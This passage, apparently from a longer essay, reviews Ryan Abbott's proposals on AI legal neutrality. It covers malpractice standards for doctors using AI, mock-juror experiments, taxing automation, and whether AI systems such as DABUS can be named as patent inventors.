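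Two later proposals have similar names but different purposes. Rane wants AI systems to behave at least as well as a reasonable person. This resembles Abbott's first stage for machines and reverses his standard for people. Rane also wants developers to study what kinds of mistakes their systems make, not just how many. Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for companies that develop AI agents. Their agents would have to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show the sources and uncertainty of their advice, check that they are still pursuing the user's goals, and keep tamper-evident logs. A court would look for these design features instead of comparing the agent's act with anyone else's.

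### Doctors who defer to machines

Abbott also applies his standard to medicine, and writes that it will be "unethical" to let doctors compete with vastly safer AI. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue that existing malpractice law will require machine diagnosis once it is demonstrably better than a doctor's, even without a new standard. They worry about the consequences and would change the law so that physicians keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

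Abbott's standard would add to the pressure on doctors to defer to the machine. A radiologist who wrongly overrules the machine has done worse than it would have, so she is liable, but if she follows it into an error, she has done exactly what it would have done and owes nothing. Fear of liability therefore gives her no reason to look for anything the machine misses. Suppose that out of 100 brain bleeds, the machine finds 95, a radiologist working alone finds 90, and the two together would find 99. If the radiologist defers to the machine, four patients miss a diagnosis they could have had.

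Abbott accepts that computers may be better than physicians at detecting some conditions and worse at others, and that using both may lead to the fewest accidents. But his standard rewards using both only if doctors also remain liable for missing what a careful doctor would have found, which again means applying the higher of the two standards.

Even this would fail if no careful doctors were left to compare with. Froomkin and colleagues expect that if machines take over a specialty such as radiology, demand for its doctors could eventually almost disappear, and students who care about salary would avoid it. Abbott's argument is strongest when the machine is far better than a doctor, but the loss of doctors matters most when the machine is only slightly better, because doctors can then still correct many of its errors.

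### How mock jurors treat a doctor who disagrees with AI

Experiments suggest that AI already affects how people judge doctors, although people do not apply anything as strict as Abbott's standard. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists. One lawsuit was over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI. That share was half when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

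These jurors seem more likely to have treated the AI's result as evidence of how visible the bleed was than as the standard of care. If the AI had been their standard, nearly all of them would have found for the radiologist when it missed the bleed and against the radiologist when it detected the bleed. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI wrongly clears a scan also reduced support for the patient from half to one-third.

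Bernstein's team also tested whether the radiologist's procedure matters. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that he failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, but only 53% did when he read it both before and after. The jurors gave him credit for taking care, whereas under Abbott's standard the second reading would make no difference, because the machine found the bleed and the radiologist didn't. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, points out that it is still unknown whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too.

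Grayson Baird, a co-author, warns that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, because wrongly disagreeing will count against them in court. Patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up tests, which everyone pays for.

The effect is smaller for treatment decisions. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepts or rejects an AI's advice and the patient is harmed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, using data from 2023 and 2024. The AI recommends either the standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer.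 Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the effect of the AI's support most clearly. Among the Americans, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. For the nonstandard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's support raised the score by 0.42 points for either dose. In Germany, physicians gave significantly higher ratings with the AI's support only for the nonstandard dose, and the public did so only for the standard one.

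When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting its advice about equally. By these ratings, a doctor could reasonably do either, which is more freedom than Abbott's standard would allow if the AI were right. But the story described the AI as a routine hospital tool, not one that outperforms doctors, so the ratings do not show how jurors would treat someone who ignored a clearly superior machine.

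American courts have sometimes demanded more than a profession's own standard. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), which Abbott cites, the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors liable for failing to test a patient for glaucoma, even though their profession's standard did not require the test. A court could likewise hold doctors liable for failing to use a cheap and reliable diagnostic AI. The best-known American ruling on professionals who use AI, however, concerned too much reliance on it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), as Yao recounts, lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. The judge sanctioned the lawyers for abandoning their role as gatekeepers.

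## Neutrality in tax and in inventorship

Abbott wants to remove a disadvantage for machines in accident law, but he thinks tax law favors them. In *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018) argue that American tax law encourages firms to automate work that a person could do more cheaply, and that the government loses revenue when they do.

### How tax can favour a more expensive machine

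American employers and employees each pay 7.65% of ordinary wages towards Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programmes. Nobody pays these taxes on a machine's work. For example, a worker paid $50,000 costs the employer $53,825. A machine that does the same job for $53,000 costs more than the worker's salary, but the firm saves $825 by buying it.

Adam Michel, a tax specialist at the libertarian Cato Institute, disputes this in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. Economists generally think employers recover most of their payroll tax by paying lower wages. If so, abolishing the tax would eventually push the salary up towards $53,825, and the firm would still prefer the machine. The illustration works best where wages cannot adjust, as with workers on the minimum wage.

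The second advantage is that firms can write off equipment early. The 2025 tax law permanently allows them to deduct the full cost in the year they buy it. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) compares a $500,000 machine with an employee who earns $500,000 over ten years. The firm deducts the machine at once but the salary at $50,000 a year. With a 21% tax on profits and 5% interest, the earlier deduction is worth about $20,000.

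Michel replies that firms deduct wages as soon as they pay them, so deducting a machine when they pay for it is equal treatment. He is right about a machine bought with cash. But if the firm borrows the money and repays it over ten years, it gets the whole deduction long before it has repaid the loan, and may be able to deduct the interest too.

Estimates of the overall bias vary widely. According to Michel, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo put the effective tax rate at around 25% on labour and 5% on equipment and software. He prefers a Treasury estimate of 17% for the average federal tax on labour and Kyle Pomerleau's estimate of roughly 25% to 35% for investment. Pomerleau's figures are average rates, which include tax on unusually high profits. A firm choosing between a worker and a machine should care more about the marginal rate, which is the tax on an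 investment barely worth making. For export-oriented investment, Tax Policy Center's *How Does the One Big Beautiful Bill Act Reform US International Taxation?* (2026) puts the marginal rate on tangible assets at about 7% in 2026, down from 10% before the 2025 law. Some bias towards equipment therefore seems likely, though probably less than the gap between 25% and 5% suggests.

### The lost revenue

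About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). To estimate how much tax revenue automation could eliminate, Abbott and Bogenschneider start from a 2017 McKinsey finding that existing technology could automate work worth $2.7 trillion a year in American wages. Workers pay between 25% and 55% of their income in taxes of all kinds, so the loss would be about $0.7 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year.

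Abbott and Bogenschneider call this method "very rough", and it gives only the gross loss. It assumes that firms automate everything they can and that displaced workers never earn anything again. Suppose a worker who earns $50,000 and pays 30% in tax loses her job to a machine, then finds another at $40,000. If her tax rate stays the same, the government loses $3,000 a year from her instead of $15,000. The government also collects tax on any extra profit her old employer makes and on the wages of the people who build the machine.

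*The Case Against Taxing Robots*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, responds to Abbott and Bogenschneider by name. It points out that American employment grew as fast as the labour force from 1850 to 2015, despite tractors and automatic telephone switches. Abbott and Bogenschneider accept that history supports optimism about jobs, but they suspect that AI is different because it may also be able to do the new jobs that automation creates.

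### Five remedies

Abbott and Bogenschneider suggest combining some of these measures:

- Reduce tax deductions for automated equipment at firms that automate heavily.
- Charge firms an automation tax when they replace workers with machines, much as many states charge employers more for unemployment insurance if they lay off more people. To stop firms from rushing to lay people off first, the tax would have to count earlier layoffs.
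- Give employers matching tax breaks for human workers, for example by abolishing the employer's payroll tax. Social Security would run out of money sooner unless the government replaced the lost revenue.
- Levy a "corporate self-employment tax" on firms whose profits are high relative to their wage bill, in place of the payroll taxes they avoid.
- Raise the corporate tax rate. This would also make early write-offs more valuable, so they would combine it with other measures.

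Neutrality and revenue can conflict. Abolishing the employer's payroll tax would remove the machine's advantage in the $50,000 example, but payroll taxes supply about a third of federal revenue. Raising the corporate rate would bring in money without changing the firm's choice. The firm deducts the cost of either the worker or the machine from its profits, so the machine remains cheaper at any rate below 100%. Abbott and Bogenschneider acknowledge that neutrality alone would not restore the lost revenue in *How Tax Policy Favors Robots over Workers*, a summary of their article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

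In *The Reasonable Robot*, Abbott prefers higher taxes on capital gains and corporate profits to a tax aimed at AI. This avoids having to decide what an AI tax would apply to. In *The Robotic Revolution*, Kisska-Schulze and Mock (2021) oppose a robot tax partly because they think "robot" cannot be defined for tax purposes. Basing the tax on layoffs would not be much easier. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that adopts AI and hires fewer new lawyers without dismissing anyone. A tax on replacing workers would also miss a new company that never employed people.

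The corporate self-employment tax doesn't require a definition of a robot, but it would also tax a company that owes its high profits to a famous brand. ITIF objects that a similar tax, based on sales per employee, would penalise firms for being productive, and the same objection applies to a tax based on profits.

Capital could also move abroad. Abbott and Bogenschneider reply that deductions are worthless in a tax haven, so firms would have little reason to put their machines there. But firms could move them to another high-tax country, and the United States would lose the investment. The risk is greater for a chatbot, which can serve American customers from a data centre overseas, than for a warehouse robot, which has to be where the goods are.

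### Tax proposals in 2026

Several American proposals from 2026 would tax AI specifically. A House bill would tax tokens, the units in which AI companies measure usage, and spend the money on housing, infrastructure and care work, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Wamhoff and colleagues note that companies define tokens themselves and that the same request can produce different counts on different models. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal would require the largest AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund. Senator Mark Warner's proposal to restrict early write-offs for data centres would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, according to Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*.

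These proposals could raise money or slow automation, but they would not make tax neutral between people and machines. A token tax, for example, would fall on a chatbot that replaces a clerk but not on a conveyor belt that replaces a porter. Abbott's later position is closer to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, which favours taxing capital income more effectively instead of imposing a narrow tax on AI.

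### Naming an AI as inventor

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for up to twenty years. Patents reward research, and applicants must publish how their inventions work. The people who build, buy and run an inventive machine respond to this reward, even though the machine does not. Abbott argues that if nobody can patent what a machine invents, firms will use inventive machines less, keep the results secret, or falsely name a person as the inventor. False naming would also devalue the credit human inventors earn.

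Abbott would therefore have applicants name the AI as the inventor, but the patent would belong to the AI's owner, and the machine would hold no rights. Inventorship would record who or what devised the invention, and ownership would provide the incentive.

Abbott's team tested this argument for Stephen Thaler, the developer of DABUS. From 2018 they filed patent applications around the world for two inventions that Thaler said DABUS had devised, a fractal-shaped food container and a flashing emergency beacon. In July 2021, South Africa issued a patent and a judge of the Federal Court of Australia held that an AI could be an inventor. South Africa's patent office, however, checks only formalities, not whether an invention deserves protection. Five judges of the Federal Court of Australia reversed the Australian decision in April 2022, and the country's High Court refused to hear an appeal.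 Thaler also lost at the European Patent Office and in the higher courts of the United States and the United Kingdom.

### What the American and British courts decided

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal court that hears American patent appeals relied on the wording of the Patent Act, which defines an inventor as an "individual". The Supreme Court had held, in a case about another statute, that this word ordinarily means a human being. Thaler's lawyers cited a provision under which the way an invention was made does not prevent a patent, which sounds like AI legal neutrality. The appeals court replied that this provision concerns how people make inventions and does not override the definition of an inventor. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

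The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). The Patents Act 1977 describes the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, which the court read as a natural person. Thaler also argued that he owned whatever his machine, DABUS, invented, as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The court held that this rule applies to physical property, not to inventions. It added that the result might have been different if Thaler had said that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a tool.

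In these judgments, the courts rejected the argument that existing statutes allow an AI to be an inventor. They did not decide whether legislators should change the statutes, and the British court said so expressly.

### Whether DABUS invented anything

The courts also never tested whether DABUS worked on its own. The British and American courts assumed that Thaler's account of what it had done was true, and the Australian appeal judges noted that nobody had explored whether the inventions had a human inventor. In 2021 a committee of epi, the professional body for European patent attorneys, complained that nobody had explained, in the applications or the later proceedings, how DABUS had devised anything. Thaler built DABUS, trained it and recognised the value of its output, so a court might have found at trial that he was the inventor.

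The broader claim that no AI invents without human help is much harder to defend in late 2026. AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that experts had failed to settle for decades. Abstract mathematics is not patentable, and people usually still choose the problem. But under American patent law, choosing the problem does not make someone an inventor. An inventor has to form a definite idea of the complete, working invention. If a chemist asks an AI for a cheaper battery material and it supplies both the compound and the method of making it, she may not have invented either.

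### Naming the human user

Some courts have given Thaler a way to obtain a patent without naming a machine as the inventor. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor and stated that he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention. In 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court allowed his application to proceed on a similar basis, because a person who recognises an AI's result as an invention and applies for a patent can count as its inventor.

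If other countries follow them, Abbott's argument from incentives is much weaker, since the firm gets its patent either way. His argument about honesty remains, because a person who types a request and recognises a good answer receives the same title as someone who worked out the invention herself.

American law is less accommodating. In November 2025, the United States Patent and Trademark Office issued new guidance that treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports a warning from the law firm Nixon Peabody that the guidance does not bind the courts, which have yet to rule on its approach, and that a defendant accused of infringement could argue that no human conceived the invention. The firm also infers from a recent ruling, *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, that a single claim without a human inventor could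 invalidate the whole patent. It advises companies to record their prompts and what each person contributed. If they cannot identify a human inventor, it suggests they consider keeping the invention secret, which is one of the results Abbott predicted.

### When cheap inventions need patents

Another weakness of the incentive argument is that inventive machines may make research so cheap that firms need less patent protection. Suppose a company can earn $10 million from a new product before competitors copy it. If the research costs $50 million, the company needs a patent to make it worthwhile. If an AI does the same research for $2 million, the company doesn't need one, and a patent would raise prices for little benefit. Medicines are different because somebody still has to pay for clinical trials, whether a person or a machine found the molecule.

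### Obviousness judged by a machine

Abbott's proposal on obviousness partly deals with this problem. An invention qualifies for a patent only if it would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the US Supreme Court described this hypothetical person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". Abbott proposes eventually replacing the person with a machine as the standard for judging obviousness.

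He set out the change in his 2019 article *Everything Is Obvious*, and the book repeats it. Patent examiners would first assume that the skilled person uses whatever AI is normal in the field. Once inventive machines become the standard way of doing research in that field, examiners would ask what such a machine would find obvious. This is the patent counterpart of the reasonable robot standard, and it would apply to human inventors too. A chemist could not patent an idea that would surprise every other chemist if an ordinary machine would have found it.

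Abbott suggests that examiners could ask whether a standard machine would reproduce the invention. For the battery material, they could give the machine the problem and the research published before the application, and see whether it proposes the same compound. They would have to decide how often it must succeed, since finding the compound in three runs out of a thousand would hardly show that it was obvious. They would also need a machine whose training data ended before the application, because later data might include descriptions of the invention.

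The standard is easier to justify for inventors than for drivers. A driver who falls short of the machine has to pay damages, while an inventor who does so is only denied a patent, and other people may use the invention freely. But the standard also limits what Abbott's proposal to name AI as an inventor can achieve. The proposal would allow more patents at first, but judging obviousness by AI would later remove many of them, particularly in fields where machines do most of the inventing. Abbott expects that as machines improve, almost everything will become obvious to them.

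Drug companies could then no longer rely on patents to pay for clinical trials of most new drugs. Governments could reward them directly for running the trials. American law already protects newly approved drugs from generic competition for several years, even without a patent.
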